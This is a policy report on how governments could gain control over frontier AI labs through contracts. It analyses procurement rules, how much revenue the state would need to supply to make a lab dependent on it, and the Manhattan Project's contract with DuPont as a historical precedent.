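# Government-led AGI programmes and the soft nationalisation of AI labs by contract

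## What soft nationalisation by contract means

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all American or American-owned. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University figures in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

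In a total nationalisation, the state takes full ownership and control of a company or a whole industry. In a soft nationalisation, the state gains growing control through contracts, rules and other levers, while the shareholders keep their shares. When it does this by contract, the government becomes a customer that a lab depends on, then uses that position to set terms. This can go as far as a government-led AGI programme, an effort to build AGI that the state directs and largely pays for, even if every engineer on it works for a private firm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, as Futurism reported in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

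### From a single purchase to a national agency

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke introduced the term "soft nationalisation" to this debate in August 2024, in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the US government would bring frontier AI research into a single project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke thought it more likely that the government would combine smaller measures, tighten them as national security concerns grew, and take ownership only as a last resort.

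They gave several reasons. The technology companies behind some of the labs are each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work is tied into the rest of their business, so a takeover would be ruinously expensive and would face years of legal and political resistance. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would fear losing that lead. Finally, the state could meet most of its security aims with far less trouble. This reason matters most, because it would hold even if a takeover were affordable. But it assumes that a company will comply when the state uses one of the lighter levers, and Cheng and Katzke left the feasibility of each lever to later research.

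Their list has thirteen sets of levers. Some are forms of supervision, such as permanent government liaisons inside the labs or seats on their boards. Others restrict what a lab may train, whom it may sell to, or whom it may hire. Shareholdings are on the list too, from a minority stake up to a full buyout. Contracts fall under a heading for government projects, which Cheng and Katzke arranged by how far each option intrudes:

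- a one-off contract for a particular technology, like those the government already has with the data company Palantir;
- a joint research programme between agencies and labs, with the Human Genome Project as the precedent;
- a development partnership, in which a lab builds models specifically for military or government use, much as Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division built secret aircraft;
- a unified national AI agency, into which the government folds the labs or their key teams.

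The last of these is hardly soft, while the first may be too mild to count as nationalisation. A reader of Cheng and Katzke's proposal objected that an ordinary government contract is not nationalisation of any kind, and that most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone using the word. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits many of the individual levers badly.

A contract gives the state real control over a lab only when losing the contract would badly hurt the lab and the terms cover how the lab behaves as well as the product, including what it trains, which uses it permits and whom it employs. An agency that buys ten thousand chatbot licences has about as much hold over the vendor as any other customer of that size. Without some test like this, every federal purchase would count as soft nationalisation, and no evidence could show the forecast of soft nationalisation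 to be wrong.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses "soft" nationalisation only for equity stakes and schemes to share AI companies' wealth. This report uses the term in Cheng and Katzke's wider sense.

### How far events have borne the forecast out

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concluded in mid-2026 that "soft nationalization is already underway". The article divides the process into three stages. First, the government uses reporting rules and tests of new models to see what the labs are doing. It then requires permission for some activities, such as releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Finally, it draws the labs into its own operations through classified development work, dependence on defence and intelligence procurement, and priority access to chips and power. On this account, the labs would probably come to resemble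 defence contractors, which are privately owned but depend on the government.

Decent evidence supports the first two stages. In 2023 the Biden administration made developers share safety-test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first and direct some industrial production. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary channel for labs to give the government 30 days' access to a model before release. That summer the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review acknowledges that much about the Fable 5 episode remains classified or disputed, and says that agencies, cloud providers and the White House improvised the decision between them.

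Very little of this involved a contract, however. The evidence supports Cheng and Katzke's view that government control of AI labs is increasing piecemeal, but it gives less support to the idea that this has happened through procurement.

Officials have also not used these levers in order from mildest to strongest. By late 2026 the federal government held equity stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute that CBS News reported in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls such stakes bids for control, in contrast to the rescues of earlier crises. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, groups equity stakes, subsidies, procurement dependence and export controls together as the places where nationalisation begins.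 This grouping seems closer to what happened than a step-by-step escalation.

Some of the voluntary arrangements may soon become compulsory. In October 2026 President Trump gave a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants the public to see the government as the "cop on the beat", and the group is considering mandatory incident reports from developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its charter also mentions a possible legal duty for labs to disclose security breaches, as Hindustan Times reported in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Some lab leaders want to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has outlined a law that would require independent audits, place evaluators inside the labs and let officials block models, according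 to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Some people, including Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, advocate outright nationalisation, but they remain a minority.

### How the federal government buys things

Congress first appropriates the money for federal purchases. Appropriations law limits what an agency may spend it on and sets how the agency must account for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Interagency Contracting* explains. The agency works out what it needs (its "requirements"). A contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign for the government, then chooses the method of purchase and the type of contract, a process that the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* describes as simple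 in theory and complicated in practice. Companies make offers, the agency picks one or several, and the parties sign.

After a contract is signed, agency officials monitor whether the contractor delivers. GAO can then review the whole process on behalf of Congress, as can the inspector general of the department concerned, an internal watchdog. In 2010, for instance, the Department of Defense's inspector general found that the department had made purchases through the Department of Energy that broke defence procurement rules.

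This gives several people the chance to say no, but they can use it well only if they understand what they are reviewing. In its 2026 study, GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth and interviewed officials at five agencies. All five agencies said they had too little access to data scientists, software engineers and similar experts. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said they had struggled even to write criteria for choosing between vendors. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, and most were far simpler than a frontier model. An agency that has trouble judging a claims-processing tool would presumably have more trouble judging progress towards AGI.

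Newspapers usually report a federal contract's ceiling, the most it can pay. The obligation, the sum the government has actually committed, may be far smaller, so a ceiling is poor evidence of how much a supplier depends on the state. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes a ten-year agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion, that the Army awarded Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets. The headsets had hardware and software problems, and the Army cut the programme back. By April 2025 it had obligated about $1.4 billion, roughly 6% of the original ceiling.

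### Who pays when the work costs more

The type of contract determines who bears the risk. Under a fixed-price contract, the parties agree on the price in advance and the contractor bears any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on a profit of $8 million. The table shows what happens if the job instead costs $150 million or $80 million.

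| Actual cost | Fixed price: government pays | Fixed price: contractor's result | Cost-plus, fixed fee: government pays | Cost-plus, fixed fee: contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $108 million | $8 million profit | $108 million | $8 million profit |
| $150 million | $108 million | $42 million loss | $158 million | $8 million profit |
| $80 million | $108 million | $28 million profit | $88 million | $8 million profit |

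The fixed price gives the contractor a strong reason to economise, but also a reason to cut corners where the buyer cannot see. The cost-plus contractor earns its fee whether or not it economises, so the buyer has to watch the spending. In practice, a firm facing a $42 million loss may renegotiate, claim extra payment because the customer changed what it wanted, or walk away. Under a cost-plus contract, the government can usually refuse to add money beyond what it has committed, but it may then own two-thirds of a project that is useless until it is finished.

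Agencies use fixed-price contracts when they can define what they want fairly precisely, and cost-reimbursement contracts when they cannot. A fixed price suits a licence for an existing chatbot, but a contract to build AGI would call for cost reimbursement, at least at the start, because nobody can yet specify AGI or estimate its cost with any confidence. This is one reason to expect a government-led programme to need unusually good supervision.

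A third instrument is the other transaction agreement, a flexible federal agreement, often for prototypes, that is exempt from most standard procurement rules. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch, including how the government pays. Congress first gave this authority to the Pentagon's advanced research agency in 1989, and later made it permanent and extended it to the whole Defense Department. The aim is to attract companies that dislike federal accounting systems, slow awards and demands for their intellectual property. GAO found that the department's obligations under such agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense made them the default for much of the department's software buying. That July, the department signed other transaction agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200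 million.

This flexibility leaves the department with a poorer view of the contractor's costs. Of 18 weapons efforts that GAO examined, ten planned to move to standard contracts before production, which officials said offer more insight into costs and less risk of overpaying. The department also struggles to track what its prototypes lead to. For fiscal year 2023, it reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype agreements, but only seven of them were standard production contracts. Prototype agreements can also reduce competition later, because if a company won its agreement competitively and completes the work, the department may award it the production work without a new competition.

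When a frontier lab and the government negotiate a contract from scratch, the lab can ask for limits on how the government uses its model, which a standard contract might not allow. The government can also ask for things that no regulation entitles it to. The terms depend largely on who needs the deal more.

### Three questions for every case

Control is easy to lose track of in a mass of contract terms, so it helps to ask who pays, who decides and who can check in each programme.

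Who pays is a question of obligations, who absorbs an overrun, and how much of the company's income comes from the government. The state is currently a small funder of AI. Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government, while corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024, according to GAO. The two figures measure different things, and the second covers far more than the frontier labs, but the size of the gap suggests that a lab with other customers can still turn down federal money.

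The party that pays may still leave the decisions to the supplier. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot it had not asked for. The decisions matter more with frontier models, where they include what to train, when to release it, and which uses to allow. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over permitted uses in early 2026. The government can also put pressure on a supplier by means outside the contract, such as a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds.

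The answer also depends on data rights, which are the buyer's rights over the designs, code or model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) behind what it has bought. The Federal Emergency Management Agency found that it could not share an AI tool's damage assessments with state and federal partners because it had not secured the necessary rights when it signed. Agencies mostly buy AI as a service, so the vendor keeps running and updating the system. An agency that holds neither the weights nor the right to move its data may face vendor lock-in, where it depends on a supplier that is too costly or slow to replace. This dependence gives the lab leverage over the state, the reverse of what soft nationalisation supposes.

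The government needs its own experts and access to the system to verify what the lab tells it about cost, performance and safety. Congress, auditors, courts and the public also need to verify what the government does with the control it has gained, and closer government oversight of the lab does not help them do that. For example, Tad DeHaven, a Cato Institute analyst, told CBS News that the administration had acquired its equity stakes without congressional approval, and compared a government that regulates companies, buys from them and also owns part of them to a referee with a stake in the teams. In the headset programme, by contrast, GAO could report the technical faults and publish what the Army had committed. Secrecy would make both kinds of checking harder in a classified AGI programme, where the terms, spending and test results might reach only a few officials and legislators with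 security clearances.

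## How much federal money would make the state a lab's main customer

A supplier accepts a customer's demands when losing the customer would hurt it more than complying. For a frontier lab, much of that harm comes from bills it must pay whether or not anyone uses its models. Suppose a lab earns $100 billion a year and has committed to spending $95 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Losing a customer worth 3% of revenue would still leave it a $2 billion profit, but losing one worth 20% would leave it with a $15 billion loss, because it couldn't cut its spending fast enough.

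Anthropic fits this picture fairly closely. Computing and infrastructure took up 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and it has to book much of its capacity years before it knows how much customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that by November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic must pay for much of this even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

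Savings weaken the effect, though. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If it lost a customer paying $20 billion a year, that reserve could replace the income for more than six years, provided nothing else went wrong. OpenAI is probably more exposed. It made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

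A customer also gains influence when the lab sets aside staff and equipment that nobody else could use. Engineers with security clearances, or a version of a model that runs only on classified networks, are hard to redeploy. Ordinary computing capacity is easier to resell while it is scarce. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, whose AI models compete with its own, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. A government that wanted a lab to depend on it would therefore gain more influence per dollar by commissioning special work than by buying the same chatbot as everyone else.

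Shareholders can add to the pressure. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion (counting shares it may yet have to issue), roughly 18 times its annualised revenue. If investors expected the government to renew a federal contract and valued the contract's revenue at the same multiple, losing $1 billion a year of that revenue would cut the company's value by about $18 billion. The estimate is crude, but it explains why managers might worry about a contract the company could easily afford to lose.

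Anthropic's founders have some protection from shareholder pressure. They control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Angry shareholders could not vote them out, but a lower share price would still make it harder for the company to raise money.

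Being a lab's main customer helps the government only if it can credibly threaten to leave. A department that has built its systems around one model cannot. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would stop relying on a single provider (Fortune, 2026). Buying from several labs makes the threat more credible, but it also splits the money, so each lab has less to lose.

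### The price of a given share

Let G be what a lab earns from the state each year and C what it earns from everyone else. The state's share of the lab's revenue is

s = G/(G + C).

Multiplying both sides by G + C gives sG + sC = G. Rearranging this gives the sum the state must spend to reach a share s:

G = C × s/(1 − s).

The federal spending required rises faster than the state's share of the lab's revenue. The state would have to spend a quarter of C to supply a fifth of that revenue, all of C to supply half, and more than twice C to supply 70%.

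Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Federal income appears to be such a small part of both figures that they can serve as estimates of C.

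| State's share of revenue | Anthropic (C = $81 billion) | OpenAI (C = $50 billion) | A lab with C = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 billion a year | $5.6 billion | $0.11 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | $12.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 50% | $81 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| 70% | $189 billion | $117 billion | $2.3 billion |

These sums are only as accurate as the revenue figures behind them. An annualised figure projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so it can be far from what the company has actually earned. According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a figure of $70 billion was circulating for OpenAI in late September, but the real number turned out to be about $50 billion, apparently because the higher one included partners' gross revenue. That correction lowers the federal spending needed to make up a fifth of OpenAI's revenue from $17.5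 billion to $12.5 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue in different ways, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

If "main customer" just means the largest one, the state could become a lab's main customer fairly cheaply. No customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together supplied about 25%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). About $9 billion a year would make the government its largest customer. But a lab that got 90% of its income elsewhere could still refuse terms it disliked. Nobody has established the share of revenue at which a lab loses that freedom. It seems reasonable to expect serious influence at a fifth, and at half the lab would have great difficulty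 surviving without the state.

The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 are small by comparison. A ceiling of $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year, about 0.12% of Anthropic's revenue. For a lab that earns $1 billion elsewhere, the same money would be 9% of its total revenue. The share depends on the lab's size as much as the contract's, and labs grow quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) put the face value of OpenAI's award at 2% of its annual recurring revenue, which was then $10 billion. Against revenue of $50 billion, the same award is 0.4%.

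### What the government pays now

Mint reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document a company prepares for investors before listing, put government contracts at under 1% of annual revenue. If that refers to 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion, those contracts brought in less than $46 million.

OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, so it has no public prospectus with an equivalent figure, but federal records suggest the share is very small. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that the largest public payout to OpenAI was $3.5 million from US Cyber Command, for training staff to use AI. The government had obligated only $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon award. These records could miss classified work and sales through other companies, and in March 2026 OpenAI agreed to sell to federal agencies through Amazon's cloud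 unit (CNA, *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit*, 2026). The true total is probably higher, but it would have to reach about $500 million a year to make up even 1% of OpenAI's revenue.

The government has also been bargaining prices down. Under an agreement that began in October 2026, OpenAI waives its licence fee for agencies, normally $15 per user per month, and charges half price for usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. The agreement sets no minimum spend, McGreevy and Mizell (2026) reported in *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees with artificial intelligence*. Google and xAI went lower, cutting their federal prices to less than 50 cents a year, according to 정 (2026) in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*.

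Even at full price, chatbot licences would not make a lab very dependent on the government. OpenAI estimates that the new agreement could reach 23 million public-sector workers, counting state, local and tribal governments. If every one of them had a $15-a-month licence, OpenAI would receive about $4.1 billion a year, or less than 8% of its revenue. Usage charges would add to this, perhaps a lot if agencies ran AI agents all day. Still, a government that negotiates low prices gains very little influence over the lab, and to gain influence through revenue it would have to spend far more than it needs to.

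The labs may accept such low prices partly because government work helps them win other business. CNA reported that large corporate clients often treat government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. A lab that lost a small federal contract could therefore lose private sales too, which the revenue share does not capture.

### How contractors compare

Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, makes most of its sales to the US government, and Palantir gets a large part of its revenue from government. A lab in Lockheed's position would have few other buyers to turn to. For Anthropic to reach a 70% federal share at its present size, the government would have to pay it $189 billion a year.

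SpaceX is a more useful comparison because it now owns a frontier lab, xAI, with which it merged at the start of 2026. The combined company's AI segment, which includes the Grok model, the social network X and computing infrastructure, accounted for 17% of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026). Semafor reported that the US government supplied a fifth of SpaceX's revenue. On the 2025 figures, that is about $3.7 billion, more than the $3.2 billion from the whole AI segment. An official who wanted something from xAI could therefore raise it in negotiations over rocket launches, even if xAI sold the government very little.

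Getting a fifth of its revenue from the federal government has not made SpaceX defer to it. The company warned investors that it might put its plans for data centres in orbit ahead of new government work, and that this could harm its relations with regulators. Anthropic is also a larger customer than the government. It pays SpaceX about $15 billion a year for computing, roughly four times the federal figure for 2025, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026).

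### A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project

A national AGI project would involve much more money. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) at its peak, and NASA received about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo programme. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, by Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the same shares of GDP were worth about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in mid-2025. Growth since then has raised the smaller figure only slightly, since each further $1 trillion of GDP adds $4 billion.

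*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts both programmes at about 0.4% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Estimates for Apollo may differ because some count the programme's own cost and others count NASA's whole budget in its peak year. Either way, $122 billion is a reasonable rough size for a very ambitious project.

Berg and Ho then asked what the larger sum would buy. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware that improved by 30% a year. Those chips, running for 100 days at 40% of their capacity, would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, and half the budget would give half as many. A separate projection from Nvidia's sales gave about 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 500 times the computing that went into the largest model at the time. They assumed ample political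 support and left out problems such as a war over Taiwan or a jump in chip prices.

If the government instead spent $122 billion a year and divided it equally among Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, each would receive $30.5 billion. The table shows the resulting shares, and the shares if the budget doubled to the Apollo level. For xAI, it uses the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment.

| Lab | Income from elsewhere | State's share at $30.5 billion | State's share at $61 billion |
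|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 27% | 43% |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 38% | 55% |
| xAI (SpaceX's AI segment) | $3.2 billion | 91% | 95% |

The xAI figures are probably too high now that Anthropic rents so much computing from SpaceX. Adding $15 billion of rent to the segment's other income would lower the 91% figure to 63%. A federal payment large enough to dominate another lab's income might barely matter to Google DeepMind, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns far more than any of these sums from advertising.

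Splitting the money equally is therefore a poor way to buy influence. The full $122 billion would make up 60% of Anthropic's revenue or 71% of OpenAI's, but giving it all to one lab would leave the state with a single supplier that it couldn't credibly threaten to leave.

The labs would also pass much of the money on to chip makers, cloud companies and power suppliers. The government could instead buy the computers itself and let the labs use them. Its payments would then not appear as lab revenue, but the labs would depend on machines they did not own.

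### Private money as the alternative

As a lab's commercial revenue grows, the state must spend more to make the lab dependent on it. Anthropic's growth in October 2026 alone added $2.5 billion a year to the cost of supplying a fifth of its revenue. Growth also reduces the influence that the state has already bought. If Anthropic's other income doubled, a federal payment of $30.5 billion would fall from 27% of its revenue to 16%. Private customers' shares have shrunk in the same way. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), but in the first nine months of 2026 that share came from five.

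Labs can also raise money from investors instead of the state. Anthropic's listing and the private share sale alongside it raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal. That is close to a year of spending on a Manhattan-sized programme. A lab that can raise this much has little reason to accept intrusive terms for federal money.

But this also means that a fall in private funding could quickly change the position, especially for a lab that spends more than it earns. OpenAI's annualised third-quarter figures are $40 billion of revenue and $43.6 billion of operating losses. If investors stopped covering those losses and the government covered all of them under a contract, the state would supply 52% of OpenAI's income even if commercial sales held steady, and more if they fell.

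The industry shows some signs of strain. OpenAI's revenue did not grow in October or November, and the company had to cut its latest funding round by $10 billion and accept a lower valuation, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic has warned that some of its computing suppliers rely on outside lenders, so tighter credit could delay capacity it has already ordered, The Business Times reported. But demand for Anthropic's shares was several times what it offered, so investors do not seem to be abandoning the industry.

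A lab in trouble could also train fewer models, raise prices or sell itself to a richer company instead of seeking a federal rescue. A rescue would require Congress to agree to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on a business that investors had just rejected. A funding crisis could plausibly make a lab dependent on the state, but only if politicians deliberately chose to support it.

### Control with little revenue

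The formula measures only the income that the state supplies, but the government can also block income from other customers. Mint reported that the Commerce Department's export restrictions on Fable 5 and a second model in June 2026 led Anthropic to turn both off for every customer. The government supplied under 1% of the company's revenue at the time.

SpaceX warned investors that it could lose existing contracts and miss out on new ones if its relations with federal agencies worsened, the usual concern of a government contractor. Anthropic warned investors that official attitudes towards it could also affect its commercial customers and partners. A lab may therefore comply with a government even if it sells that government almost nothing.

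The government can use an order to keep a model off the market without paying the lab, but it would struggle to make unwilling researchers design a better one, and they could resign if it tried. To run an AGI programme, it would need their cooperation for years, and large contracts are one way to get it.

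## The Manhattan Project and the contractor-run weapons laboratories

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the US government during the Second World War, and it depended on private firms to do so. The Army took charge in 1942 and hired companies and universities to do most of the research, construction and production. One of the largest companies worked for a fee of one dollar. By official counts, the project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, roughly $35 billion in today's money. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, most of them construction workers. Supporters of a national AGI project often cite it as their model.

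### Why the Army wanted DuPont

One route to a bomb used plutonium, a metal that barely exists in nature. Physicists can make it by exposing uranium to neutrons in a nuclear reactor, then separating out the plutonium chemically. In September 1943 the government, the University of Chicago and DuPont, a chemicals and explosives company, agreed a long description of the job, which survives as the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. Laboratories had by then made about four millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the government wanted about a pound a day. The first experimental reactor ran at 0.2 kilowatts, and each production reactor would have to run at 250,000. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's account of the project, that no engineer "in his right mind" would attempt such an increase in a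 single stage in peacetime.

The Army first gave the construction work to a single engineering firm, Stone and Webster, but by October 1942 the project was too complicated and too spread out for one company. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had taken over the project the month before, wanted DuPont for the plutonium plant. DuPont designed, built and ran its own factories. In the First World War it had built an explosives plant in Tennessee and a town for 30,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*.

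The Army drew DuPont in by stages. DuPont lent engineers to the university's Metallurgical Laboratory, the site of the plutonium research, for work that the Army would not describe. In October 1942 the company agreed to help design a small separation plant without knowing what the plant was for. The government did not explain the purpose until November, when it let DuPont's engineers spend three days reviewing the research. They found serious difficulties, but none that was certain to make the attempt fail.

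DuPont then suggested that the government compare plutonium with two rival processes before committing itself. The government set up a committee of five to do this, including three DuPont employees. Their majority did not create the usual conflict of interest, because DuPont did not want the contract. The company was already short of technical staff, had no experience of nuclear physics, and thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely.

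Groves persuaded DuPont to take part by telling its president, Walter Carpenter, that Roosevelt considered the work vital and that the war's outcome might depend on it. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Crawford Greenewalt, who managed DuPont's dealings with the scientists, later called accepting the work a "patriotic duty". DuPont signed a provisional contract in December 1942 and had worked for about nine months by the time the full contract was ready.

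The government's influence over DuPont therefore had almost nothing to do with how much of the company's revenue came from government work. In a national emergency, a state may be able to get a reluctant company's help without making it financially dependent. An AI lab might respond to the same appeal if its managers and staff believed the emergency was real, but DuPont's cooperation on these terms ended soon after the war.

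### The terms of the contract

DuPont worked under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract with a fee of $1. People had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders refused any profit to avoid being accused of profiteering again. Lawyers still wanted a fee in the contract, so the parties settled on a dollar, according to a first-hand account reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*. The government repaid the direct costs and gave DuPont an allowance for overheads, which certified accountants audited. The company had to return whatever it did not spend.

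As with any cost-plus contract, the buyer had to monitor spending. DuPont gave only rough cost estimates, on the understanding that speed, reliable production and safety came first, so the Army needed people who could judge whether an expense was reasonable.

The government kept ownership of the reactors and separation plants that DuPont built at Hanford, in Washington State. It bought about 195 square miles there, leased a further 400 around it, and supplied the uranium. DuPont handed over the plutonium on the site, and the government took full responsibility for it from then on. The government also took the patents from the work. The official history by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, describes a presidential order to control the project through patents. Officials put a standard clause assigning patent rights into new contracts and began renegotiating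 older ones. The government could therefore bring in another operator without buying the plant or licensing the designs from DuPont.

In return, DuPont asked for protection against losses and liability. According to the 1943 memorandum, a reactor could explode and spread radioactive smoke over the surrounding country if it lost its cooling water for a few seconds and the safety devices failed. DuPont would not risk its existence on a hazard nobody could measure. The government agreed to cover the consequences of the company's decisions and of its employees' "acts or omissions", and Roosevelt initialled a letter approving the arrangement.

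DuPont's request for indemnity was reasonable, and the government probably would not have got the company without agreeing to it. But indemnifying a contractor removes much of its financial reason to be careful, so the government needs to judge the safety of the work for itself. The same would be true if a state promised to cover an AI lab's losses from a catastrophic accident.

### Who settled technical disputes

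DuPont insisted on complete control of the engineering. Groves and Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, were happy to agree because this spared them much of the work of coordinating a university with a manufacturer. But the university reviewed every major technical decision and had to agree before DuPont acted on it, and the government also approved each one.

The choice of coolant shows how this worked. In November 1942 the laboratory favoured helium gas, and DuPont at first accepted its plan. A group under the physicist Eugene Wigner had been studying water cooling and produced a detailed report in January 1943. DuPont's engineers looked at both designs and switched to water because they worried that radioactive gas would leak, that they could not get large blowers in time, and that loading and unloading the uranium would be difficult. Water had its own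 drawbacks, chiefly corrosion and a more complicated reactor. Smyth reported in 1945 that the scientific information was still incomplete, but that people on the project generally agreed water had been the right choice.

The government decided how much to build. DuPont had first planned four large reactors, which together might have produced 600 grams of plutonium a day. Officials said the military would need plutonium in lots of 15 to 18 kilograms. DuPont calculated when one, two, three or four reactors could deliver each lot, and the Army's contracting officer chose three, which were expected to produce 450 grams a day, or one lot every 33 to 40 days. He could make a sensible decision because he knew what the plutonium was for and how much the Army needed.

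DuPont's caution also corrected a mistake by the physicists. The original design had about 1,500 tubes for uranium, but DuPont's engineers made room for 2,004. The parties had recognised in the 1943 memorandum that radioactive by-products might "poison" a reactor by absorbing neutrons. When the first production reactor started in September 1944, one such by-product, xenon, absorbed enough neutrons to shut it down. DuPont could overcome the effect by filling the extra tubes with uranium, without rebuilding the reactor. Hanford's plutonium went into the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in August 1945.

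The government was a capable customer largely because it had two sets of experts who did not work for each other. The Chicago scientists understood the physics, DuPont understood industrial production, and the Army could ask each about the other's proposals. Relations were tense at first, but each side had to explain its proposals to people who could spot errors.

### Who outside the project could check it

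Hardly anyone outside the project could check it, and only a few people inside knew the whole of it. Engineers and supervisors knew what they had to do but not why, and draughtsmen and construction workers did not know what they were building. The parties to the 1943 memorandum accepted that "extreme secrecy has adversely affected speed, quality and assurance of performance".

The War Department hid the money in general Army appropriations. It briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944, after work at the main sites was well under way, and most members voted for the funds without knowing what they were for.

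The project came closest to an outside investigation in June 1943, when Senator Harry Truman's special committee on the national defence programme, which looked for waste in war spending, began asking about land purchases near Pasco, the town closest to Hanford. Groves had Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry Truman*. Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945.

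Truman's decision not to investigate Hanford is easy to defend. There is no sign that his committee would have uncovered serious misconduct there, and an open inquiry might have revealed the project to Germany. The decision did leave Congress relying on the personal word of Stimson, whose department was running the programme. Stimson had an excellent reputation, but a later official in his position might not.

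### Civilian control and the 1946 Act

After the war, Congress had to decide who would own the plants and who would control the work. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers hold the top posts in a new atomic agency and imposed heavy penalties for security breaches. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians, and Congress passed it after adding a liaison committee through which the military could press its views. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

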